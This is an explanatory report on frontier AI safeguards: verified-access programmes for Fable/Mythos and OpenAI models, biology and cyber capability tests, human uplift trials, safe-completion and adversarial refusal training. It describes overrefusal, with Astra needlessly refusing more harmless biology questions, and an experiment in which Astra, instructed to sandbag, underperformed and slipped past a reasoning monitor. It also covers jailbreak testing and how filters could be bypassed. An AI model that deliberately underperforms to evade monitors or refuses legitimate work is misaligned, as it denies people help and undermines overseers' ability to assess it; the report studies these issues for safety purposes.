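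### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable's restrictions do not come from a weaker model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards.

The first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came out in June 2026. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough to release a Mythos-class model publicly, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Version 5.2 follows the same arrangement, and in *Claude Mythos 5.2* Anthropic invites security teams and life scientists to apply.

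Pairing Fable with Mythos lets Anthropic admit a new group of users without training another model. The drawback is that Fable has all of Mythos's capabilities behind its filters. When the filters flag a cyber request, most of Anthropic's products send it to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, but that is true only as long as nobody gets past the filters.

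Anthropic's enterprise customers can benefit from Mythos without joining an access programme by using Claude Security, which runs on it. The product scans a company's code for flaws and suggests patches, which a person then reviews. This may be enough for a hospital group that only wants its own software checked.

### Programmes for verified users

Anthropic's vetting began with exemptions. In 2025 the company let some users bypass its filters against weapons misuse after staff checked whether each user's organisation was legitimate, complied with Anthropic's policy and had good information security. Anthropic now runs two formal programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

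The cyber programme has had three tiers since October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets them out as follows.

| Tier | Work it opens up | Who can apply | What Anthropic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Identity, the applicant's security work, basic account security |
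| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and other attack tools | Organisations only, up to 75 users | All of the above, plus evidence of professional testing, stricter account security and background checks on staff |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations only, up to 25 users | All of the above, plus authority to test such systems and a reason why Red Team Access is not enough; the US government takes part in the review |

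An individual needs a passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. A company whose own staff attack its systems to test them (a red team) must also confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. An outside testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw.

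Approval covers an organisation's work on its own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission for each service. Usually, the firm's staff operate the model and the client sees only the finished report, not the model's raw output.

At every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. This list is shorter than Fable's prohibited category. For example, red teams are allowed to develop offensive tools, some of which would probably count as malware if a member of the public asked for them. So some of what Fable prohibits is prohibited only to unverified users. Approval for cyber work does not loosen the biology filters.

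The Life Sciences Verification Program is the equivalent for biology. It gives professionals access to Mythos and other Claude models with filters that permit more research and development, while the other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by August 2026.

OpenAI has parallel programmes, Trusted Access for Cyber and Trusted Access for Biology Research. For cyber, Axios reported that OpenAI gave unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes enrolling in OpenAI's cyber programme and then applying to Anthropic's, and calls the two similar.

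OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service only to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things.

OpenAI has also measured what GPT-6 Astra does under the looser rules of Daybreak Blue, its programme for cyber defenders, which began with a limited set of organisations. Astra completed 92% of authorised proof-of-concept tasks, in which the model demonstrates that a flaw can be exploited, up from 2.4%. It completed 76.9% of red-teaming tasks, up from 7.4%, and all the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. On a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests, its completion rate stayed at 3.5%.

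OpenAI seems to have opened up particular kinds of defensive work and left most other requests blocked. If the programme had switched the safeguards off entirely, Astra should have completed far more of the arbitrary requests too. The results don't measure whether the people OpenAI approves are trustworthy. Even approved red teams would fail to get help with nearly a quarter of these tasks.

### The case for vetting and its costs

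Without vetting, a company has to apply one rule to everyone. Blocking exploit writing denies professional testers a tool that attackers may find elsewhere, while allowing it lets anyone with an account use the model to break into systems. Vetting lets a company keep strict defaults for the public and make exceptions for verified professionals, based on evidence that is harder to fake than a claim in a prompt.

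Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whose work Anthropic's filters blocked in the morning and who had approval three hours later. The newsletter calls the block the right decision. It suggests that early approvals went to people with public work tied to a specific organisation, such as conference talks or credited discoveries. This is one writer's impression, but it fits the evidence Anthropic now asks for.

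Checking for a public record is sensible because criminals would need a lot of time and money to build one, but so would a talented student or a researcher who works under a pseudonym. Independent researchers can apply for Defense Access but not for the higher tiers, however good they are. A small testing firm without an accreditation or a credited discovery needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and proof of recent work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but says high demand is delaying Red Team Access decisions.

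Foreign organisations face further obstacles. At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, but said it was working with the US government to add more domestic and foreign partners. It had earlier extended Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Mythos models with selected defenders, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Anthropic says it considers the laws where an applicant operates and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access.

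A government could order a local security firm to use the model on its behalf. The firm's honesty does not remove this risk, so a reputable company may lose access because of its location. Hospitals and power stations in that country still need protection from the same attackers. Restricting access there may keep the model away from a hostile government, while leaving ordinary victims easier to attack.

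Verified users also give up some privacy. Besides identity documents, Anthropic by default requires 30 days of data retention for Mythos models so that it can monitor for misuse. This could deter a researcher who studies government spyware and does not want a company to keep a record of the work. Anthropic is developing a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. The system is for organisations, so independent researchers would not get the same privacy.

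Identity checks do not stop someone from stealing a verified account, which is more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one because its filters are looser. OpenAI's list of threats includes compromised trusted identities and approved users who go beyond the work they described. Anthropic limits the number of users in the higher tiers and requires strong login protection. From 15 December 2026 it will also stop accepting long-lived access keys for Defense Access. These measures make theft harder, but companies still have to monitor verified users because an approved employee who turns dishonest already has a valid login.

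The hardest objection to answer is about who decides. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, though government red teams may apply. This may be reasonable, but it is also a political judgement by a private company. The US government also takes part in decisions about Specialized Access, which adds public authority for Americans but means applicants elsewhere must satisfy a foreign government.

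Anthropic says it can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. The published criteria make these decisions easier to question than the case-by-case exemptions of 2025. But for most applicants, the same company writes the criteria, judges the application and decides whether the user has broken the rules. A testing firm that loses access may also lose clients to competitors that still have it, so it has good reason to want an independent appeal.

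## Capability tests and human trials: how much help an unrestricted model gives

Filters that interrupt a chemist's work and programmes that check users' passports are justified only if an unrestricted model would help someone cause serious harm. To find out, researchers test what a model can do by itself and whether people with a model do better than people without one. In biology, the best models now beat experts on hard written tests, but in a 2025 laboratory trial, beginners with chatbots finished the main tasks about as rarely as beginners without them.

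### Testing a model that does not refuse

An ordinary model is poorly suited to these tests because it may refuse questions it could answer. Companies therefore use *helpful-only models*, internal versions without refusal training. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* explains that switching off a product's filters is not enough, because the model itself has still learned to refuse. SecureBio tests models for biological risks, and OpenAI gave it both the ordinary and helpful-only versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra.

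For some tests, OpenAI uses the ordinary model and counts every refusal as a correct answer. On 60 questions about laboratory know-how, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%. The higher score is an upper bound, since Astra would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong.

Anthropic did much of its biology testing on an early helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1, which still refused occasionally. The company also suspects that this version had somewhat worse scientific judgement than the finished model, so the tests may understate what that model could do without safeguards.

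A test can also understate what a model can do if the model underperforms on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The same kind of monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it underperforms on its own, but OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

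### Question sets with expert scores

The cheapest kind of test is a set of hard questions that human experts have also answered. The best-known example in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. To get credit, a person or model must pick every true statement and no false ones. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%, while Mythos 5.1 scored 58%.

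The virologists' low average partly reflects the strict marking and does not mean they get four out of five decisions wrong in their own laboratories. Small differences between models mean little, since Claude Opus 5 went from slightly ahead of Mythos 5 to slightly behind it when Anthropic updated the software that runs the test.

OpenAI uses the virology test and three other tests to judge whether a model has reached its High level for biology. The expert mark in the table is roughly the score of an expert who does better than 80% of other experts. For the know-how questions, it is instead the score the experts would get as a group if they always gave their most common answer.

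| Test | What it asks | Expert mark | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 questions about problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published protocols | 108 questions about serious mistakes in well-known procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical know-how | 60 questions on things that people mostly learn by doing the work or knowing those who do | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
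| Unpublished protocols | 156 questions about realistic mistakes in procedures that scientists wrote up from their own work | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four marks with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI therefore treats it as High as a precaution, but says laboratory studies with people might eventually change that conclusion.

SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human expert on all four of its knowledge tests. One test covers niche facts that only a handful of specialists know, and the model got 68% of the questions right. But SecureBio's scientists found that the model still needed human input because its judgement was limited.

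### Longer tasks

Making a weapon takes far more than answering exam questions, so testers also set agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools and works through many steps without help. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks about planning how to obtain a pathogen. Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable.

The most informative of these tasks may be one that Anthropic ran with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The model receives RNA sequences with a numerical score for each, but no explanation of what the scores measure. It must predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that would score highly. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same task to 57 of the strongest American specialists in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5.1 predicted scores better on average than nine in ten of them, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human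 result. The data are unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

Software usually grades these tasks, and the grades can be wrong. In one test, a model tries to design DNA that would get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens. But the automatic grading can reject designs that might work and pass others that are biologically useless, so Anthropic plans to drop the test. SecureBio reported a much higher success rate for the helpful-only GPT-5.6 Sol on a similar test, where the model had found a known weakness that would be inconvenient to use in practice.

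OpenAI has four separate tests for its Critical level in biology, which concerns highly dangerous new threats. In each, a model must predict how biological molecules or viruses will behave, for example which variants of a harmless virus will assemble properly. OpenAI ran tests in the most sensitive areas on a helpful-only version. Astra did not reach OpenAI's warning level on any of the four. Three of the tests are new, and OpenAI expects to change their methods and thresholds as it learns more.

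### Expert ratings and planning exercises

Experts can judge qualities that are hard to turn into an exam question, such as whether a plan would work in practice. Anthropic asked specialists in biology and chemical defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and then rate the model's help from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. A 2 means it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in the expert's knowledge of neighbouring fields, and a 4 means it offered insights that only a few people in the world could provide.

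The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a 0. Nobody gave it a 4. With so few raters, one person's poor session with the model can change the overall result, and the chemists' disagreement suggests that the result depends heavily on who is asking and what they ask.

The experts thought most of the scenarios were feasible, but they had guided the model themselves. Anthropic's STEM fellows, who are scientists and engineers but not weapons specialists, tried a similar exercise, and raters found their plans only marginally feasible. The model had contributed a lot to the design, but the laboratory procedures and practical arrangements had large gaps.

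Anthropic also tested whether the model could make up for missing expertise on a defensive task. Five PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The specialists' main advantage was noticing technical details the model had missed, such as a conflict between several resistance genes. This is decent evidence that a model can help a trained biologist work in an unfamiliar specialty, though five teams are too few to say how much.

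Seven of the nine participants who answered said the task would have been impossible without the model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because no team tried the task without a model. After using the model for 16 hours, participants may also be poor judges of how they would have managed without it.

Newer models have since replaced Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, with only modestly different biology results. Version 5.2 followed on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In planning exercises quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that the plans teams made with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for plans made with Opus 5.5. But no plan has yet scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so Mythos 5.2 seems to make planning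 much faster without making the plans much more workable.

### Trials with and without a model

To measure uplift directly, researchers need a comparison group. In a randomised trial, they randomly assign some participants to use the model and others to use only the internet. If the model group does better by more than chance would explain, the model probably caused the difference.

OpenAI ran an early trial of this kind with GPT-4 and published it in January 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, gave them all internet access, and gave half of each group GPT-4 as well. The participants wrote answers about the steps in creating a biological threat, and experts marked the answers. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the groups with GPT-4 averaged less than a point higher than those without it, too small a difference to rule out chance. GPT-4 is now far out of date,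 and the participants only had to write about laboratory work.

A later trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience to do the work themselves. From June to August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

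Both groups could use search engines, scientific databases and YouTube. One group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They received a goal, such as keeping cells alive through three rounds of growth, and had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff assessing the results did not know which group a sample came from.

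The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the chatbot group, 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

The trial would probably have missed a moderate benefit from the models, so its result does not show that they were useless. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to succeed. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if a model doubled a participant's odds of finishing.

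The smaller measures suggest that the chatbot helped. In the chatbot group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference fell just short of statistical significance overall but reached it among people who attended nearly every session. The chatbot group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

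After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that a chatbot made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 out of 100 beginners would succeed at a task with only the internet, the best guess is that 14 would succeed with a chatbot, but the number could be as low as 7 or as high as 26. So these models probably did not make the average beginner several times more likely to succeed, but they may well have helped a little.

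### Why high scores did not bring success in the laboratory

The usual explanation is that biology depends on manual skill, which a chatbot cannot pass on in writing. The trial provides some support for this, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Presumably, a technique is easier to copy after watching someone do it.

Manual skill cannot be the whole explanation, though. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which people had expected to be especially hard for beginners because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. The chatbots also seemed to help most with this task. They did worst with DNA assembly, much of which is planning at a desk, and often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants who used chatbots sent in their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things.

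A better explanation may be that beginners cannot tell when a model is wrong. Anthropic's testers found the same problem with Mythos 5.1 a year later. The model gave overly optimistic plans and sometimes guessed at quantities. It readily corrected itself when users knew enough to challenge it, but other users kept working from its mistakes. Question sets don't reveal this weakness because the experts who write them have already decided what to ask and which details matter.

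The participants may also have used the models badly. They had all taken a four-hour course on using chatbots before the trial, and they sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. A photo of a dish of cells might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. Heavy users did no better at growing cells than light users. Over the eight weeks, the people with chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while the people without them became more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

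A more serious objection to applying the result today is that the models are old. Most of the work used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only for the last two weeks. Those models were no longer the best available when Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Any trial that lasts eight weeks and takes months to analyse will have this problem.

The leading models of 2025 already outperformed experts on biology tests, so their age cannot explain the gap between their test scores and the little practical help they gave in the trial. A current model might give more help. Mythos 5.1's results in the RNA task suggest that models have improved at working with sequences, which was a weak point in the trial. But its testers found bad estimates and plans that ignored practical limits, so it could be better at choosing DNA and still mislead a beginner in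 the laboratory.

OpenAI thinks two of the four question sets in the table may also be *saturated*, meaning that better models no longer get noticeably better scores on them. Saturation makes it hard to tell how much a new model has improved, but unlike a leak of the answers, it does not make the existing scores too high. A model that had seen the answers in training could repeat them without understanding the work.

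Leaked answers don't seem to be the main explanation either. Both the practical know-how questions and the unpublished protocols came from material that wasn't online. Astra scored above the expert mark on the unpublished protocols and below it on the well-known published ones, the opposite of what you would expect if it had memorised the answers. The comparison is rough because different experts set the two marks, but it suggests that the models have real knowledge that beginners struggle to use.

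The last explanation concerns who took part. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied biology or a related subject. They were paid by the hour and could not study the tasks at home. A determined attacker could work longer and ask other people for help. On the other hand, the trial gave everyone a working laboratory, and they did not have to obtain materials, as a real attacker would. It also tested the tasks separately, so no one had to complete a whole project.

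Some of these differences make the result overstate the real risk and others make it understate it, so nobody can simply adjust the result up or down. The word "novice" also covers very different people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of biology work done on a computer, used 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy for the written tests. For the coding tasks, it used 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds who could already program.

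The companies' decisions to treat their models as dangerous rest more on tests of the models' knowledge than on proof that the models have helped beginners in a laboratory. I still think this is reasonable for a company that cannot wait a year for each trial, because wasting researchers' time on a false alarm is less harmful than missing a danger that could kill many people. The evidence supports concern about people with some scientific training, who can recognise a bad answer, more than concern about complete beginners.

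### Why cybersecurity tests can disagree

A cyberattack happens on a computer, so a model can attempt the real task without anyone doing lab work. Success is also easier to check, because testers can see whether the code broke into the system. Test scores should therefore predict real-world performance better than they do in biology, as long as the test targets resemble real ones.

When OpenAI released Astra, it confirmed the Critical cyber rating it could not rule out in August. The rating means that the model can break into many well-protected systems unaided. OpenAI's tests included supervised work on a browser and an operating system, which are much harder targets than the small puzzles in many cyber tests.

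The security company Irregular also tested Astra. The model solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. That is a large improvement in one generation, but Astra did not succeed against any target with all its protections in place.

These results look inconsistent because the two kinds of test measure different things. A fixed set of challenges measures how often a model succeeds under the same conditions each time, while a supervised test on one large product can show whether it is able to succeed at all, perhaps after many attempts with better tools and a bigger budget. The supervisors may also affect the result. If they only watch for accidents, the model succeeds on its own, but if they point out a dead end, they deserve some of the credit.

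Results also depend on the target, because modern software has several layers of defence and an attacker may need a separate flaw to get through each one. A model that breaks through all but the last still fails the test. OpenAI also warns that its tests give a lower limit on what a model can do, because more time or different tools might bring out more. For the same reason, the failures in Irregular's tests do not prove that Astra could never break into a hardened system.

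Anthropic's results show why it matters which part of an attack a test covers. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test Anthropic reported, and Mythos 5.1 already turned known Firefox crashes into working exploits almost every time. Yet Anthropic sees no sign that Opus 5.5 can develop new kinds of attack. A test that starts from a known crash doesn't measure whether a model can find one, and a model can be excellent at applying familiar methods without being able to invent new ones.

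This distinction is little comfort to many victims. A small hospital with old software and no security staff is nothing like a fully hardened target, and an attacker would not need a new method to break into it.

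## Experiments on training models to refuse or answer safely

A public chatbot would usually refuse to help an attacker break into a hospital, because developers train the models they sell to withhold help that versions trained only to be helpful would give. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra, this training prevented almost every seriously dangerous answer in biology. But Astra also refused more harmless biology questions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

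### How a model learns to decline

OpenAI starts by sorting sensitive requests into categories, such as illegal activity, sexual content and privacy, and writing a specification for each that distinguishes safe answers from unsafe ones.

The developer then needs examples of good behaviour. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI produces them. A model receives a request together with the relevant rules, reasons about how they apply and writes an answer. A second model, which also has the rules, discards the examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI trains the new model on the rest but removes the rules from the requests, so the model has to learn to recall and apply the rules.

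xAI also trains its model on demonstrations of correct refusals, according to the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). For customers who build their own products on the model, xAI puts a fixed reminder of its safety policy at the start of the model's instructions.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers a request, a grading model scores the answer, and the training software adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. After many rounds, the scoring criteria largely determine what kind of answer the model gives.

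### Two ways to score an answer

OpenAI used to score a model on whether it correctly chose between answering and refusing. This works when a request is plainly harmless or plainly malicious, but many requests are neither. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter post on the same research, gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person may be preparing for a public holiday, doing a school project or building a bomb.

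Yuan and colleagues tried a more technical version of the question on o3, an OpenAI model with the older refusal training. They asked for the same information in two wordings. The model answered the first in full but refused the second in one sentence, because the second sounded more like a request for weapons instructions.

They also gave the first wording to GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to give safe completions. GPT-5 declined to provide the figures and explained why. It advised the user to follow fire-safety standards, work under a licensed professional and get specifications from the manufacturer, and offered to write a list of questions for the supplier. Someone organising a real display would get less from this answer than from o3's full one, but would at least know what to do next.

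OpenAI's safe-completion reward multiplies two scores, each between 0 and 1. The safety score is 1 if the answer follows the policy, 0 if it seriously breaks it, and in between for minor violations. The usefulness score is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal well and offers good alternatives.

The table shows how both methods might grade three answers to the fireworks question if the policy forbids giving the exact figures. The table's numbers are invented.

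| Answer | Older reward, if the grader thinks the question is harmless | Older reward, if the grader thinks it is dangerous | Safety × usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all the figures | 1 | 0 | 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0 | 1 | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 |
| Withholds the figures, explains why and suggests safe next steps | 0 | 1 | 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.60 |

The older reward depends on guessing the user's intent and gives no credit for explaining a refusal. Under the newer one, the third answer scores highest whoever is asking. Multiplying the safety and usefulness scores also prevents a very useful answer from offsetting its lack of safety. If OpenAI added the scores instead, an answer with a safety score of 0 and a usefulness score of 1 would earn the same reward as a safe answer with no usefulness.

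OpenAI changed its rules on illegal activity at the same time. The model previously had to refuse requests for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, but under the new rules it should consider whether its answer would make the harmful act materially easier. It can therefore give a broad overview of well-known methods when a user asks how car thieves work. But if a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would give to someone else.

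*ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a more cautious method, which steers a model's answers while it runs. The model refuses the same requests as before, but the method tries to make those refusals more informative. This avoids the main risk of safe completion, that a model trained to help as far as possible may reveal a little too much.

### What OpenAI's comparison found

Yuan and colleagues tested the new method in a controlled experiment by training two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. This comparison covers real products, but GPT-5 was also newer and more capable, so its safety training may not explain the whole difference.

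The researchers used about 9,000 sensitive requests from real ChatGPT conversations and had each model answer every request four times. Another AI model sorted the requests by apparent intent and graded the answers. In the controlled experiment, the model given safe-completion training was safer on dual-use requests than the one trained to refuse, and about as safe on harmless and malicious requests. GPT-5 Thinking's safety score was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

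When the models with the new training gave unsafe answers, those answers were also less harmful. On 620 requests related to biological risk, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled experiment, the two versions were equally safe on these biology requests, but the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale.

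Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than a full point, mostly because of how the scale works. A bare refusal gets the lowest mark, a refusal with safety information gets a 2, and one with useful alternatives can get a 3. The model can therefore gain a point by refusing more informatively. The grader also tended to label ambiguous requests as malicious, so some of the extra help probably went to people with legitimate reasons to ask.

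One result does support the worry about giving too much away. In the controlled experiment, the safe-completion version was slightly less safe than the refusal version on malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor. Accepting minor failures would be reasonable for most crimes, where a vague answer adds little to what someone could find with a search engine, but less reasonable in a field where a single missing detail matters.

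An AI grader may miss the same problems as the models it grades, so OpenAI also recruited people to compare answers to 2,000 requests, most of them about illegal activity. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy.

| Reviewers' judgement | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which this answer was the more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

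The reviewers' preference for the safe-completion answers is the strongest evidence that the method improves on plain refusal, because it doesn't depend on OpenAI's rules or grading model. The reviewers' safety ratings are less reliable for technical subjects, because OpenAI chose people who were good at office work, and they might not notice a dangerous detail in an answer about virology.

### Training against an automated attacker

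Developers use *adversarial training* to prepare a model for people who try to get around its training, which ordinary examples don't do. An automated attacker finds requests that the model handles badly, and the developer then trains the model to handle them properly. OpenAI built an attacker called GPT-Red to do this. According to IT Brief UK, it sends a prompt, analyzes the target's response and tries again. As the model improves, the attacker has to find new weaknesses, which provide more training material.

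This training can also make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble attacks, so developers need to correct both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. OpenAI says it worked on both for GPT-6 Astra, concentrating on areas where earlier models had been weak.

Another danger is that the model may learn to resist the attacker used in training but remain vulnerable to others. To check for this, OpenAI used a separate attacker that had not produced any training data to write half of the prompts in its tests of known jailbreaks. Astra refused most of these prompts and did better than earlier models.

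The comparison with earlier models favors Astra because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat those models. In a second, more informative test, attackers quite different from the ones in training held whole conversations with Astra and changed their approach as they went. Astra again did better than its predecessors.

In this second test, Astra passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts. Even a model that resists 99% of attempts would have only about a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row (0.99 to the power of 100), assuming each attempt is independent. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the true chance could be lower. A near-perfect refusal rate may therefore give little protection against someone with plenty of time, unless another safeguard detects the repeated attempts.

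Testing with a held-out attacker can show that Astra learned to resist more than the attacker it trained against. But OpenAI built both, and people outside the company may think of approaches that none of OpenAI's attackers would try.

### Safer biology answers and more needless refusals

OpenAI tests biology refusals with artificial requests, red-teaming prompts and requests from real use, and keeps all of them out of the training data. A score of 1 is perfect in every row.

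| Type of request | What the score measures | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe answers | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use | Safe answers | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign | Requests not overrefused | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

For every 1,000 severe requests, Astra would give about 2 unsafe answers, compared with 57 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For every 1,000 dual-use requests, Astra would give 30 unsafe answers, compared with 89 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra would wrongly refuse 22 of every 1,000 harmless requests, twice as many as GPT-5.6 Sol.

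Whether this is a good trade depends partly on how common each kind of request is. Suppose people send a model 1 million harmless biology questions and 100 severe ones. At these rates, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra would prevent five or six dangerous answers and cause 11,000 more needless refusals. Most people would accept the extra refusals if each dangerous answer could seriously help someone make a weapon. But if most of those answers only repeated a textbook, the students and doctors who were refused could fairly complain. The real number of needless refusals is probably lower, because test questions tend to be harder than everyday ones.

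Astra scores better than GPT-5.5 on all three types of request, so better training can reduce unsafe answers and needless refusals at the same time. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came between them, made far fewer needless refusals than GPT-5.5 but gave slightly more unsafe answers. Astra is much safer than Sol, with slightly more needless refusals. OpenAI says that Astra improved on both safety and helpfulness across all subjects taken together, so biology is an exception.

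OpenAI also trained Astra to follow stricter limits that the company can switch on for risky accounts. When these limits are on, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity work it would normally do. For example, a user who repeatedly tries to build attack tools might lose help with testing a flaw, while other customers notice no change.

In biology, Astra scores 0.977 for safety under the stricter limits. This is not directly comparable with its usual score of 0.970 on dual-use requests, because the stricter limits cover more of those requests. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless requests Astra refuses under the stricter limits. That number matters to anyone the company has flagged by mistake. The limits are likely to affect security researchers and biologists most, because their normal work can look suspicious.

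Refusal training does not always carry over to the next model. OpenAI adjusted the limits on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, after finding that it resisted jailbreaks less well, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that an early version with its classifiers off rarely refused requests in one external biology test, and that OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in that test.

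### Ordinary harms and younger users

Refusal training must also address everyday harms such as fraud and harassment, where newer models are not always better. Anthropic calls its results for Claude Mythos 5.1 mixed. The model rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects, but it gave undesirable responses to harmful single-message requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In longer conversations, it did about as well as Mythos 5.

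Mythos 5.1 did better on Anthropic's own website, where the company adds safety instructions to every conversation. Anthropic had also relied on such instructions with Mythos 5, which handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. The company says that updating the instructions largely fixed the problems.

Instructions like these are useful because a company can change them in an afternoon, while retraining a model takes much longer. But they protect only the people who use that website. A business that builds its own chatbot on Claude writes its own instructions, and its customers may get the weaker behaviour. xAI's fixed reminder is one way to protect those customers too.

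OpenAI trained Astra to apply stricter limits when the company knows or predicts that a user is under 18. These limits cover sexual content, eating disorders, self-harm, graphic violence, emotional dependence, dangerous activities, and age-restricted goods. For example, the model should not take part in romantic role-play with a teenager or present itself as a substitute for friends.

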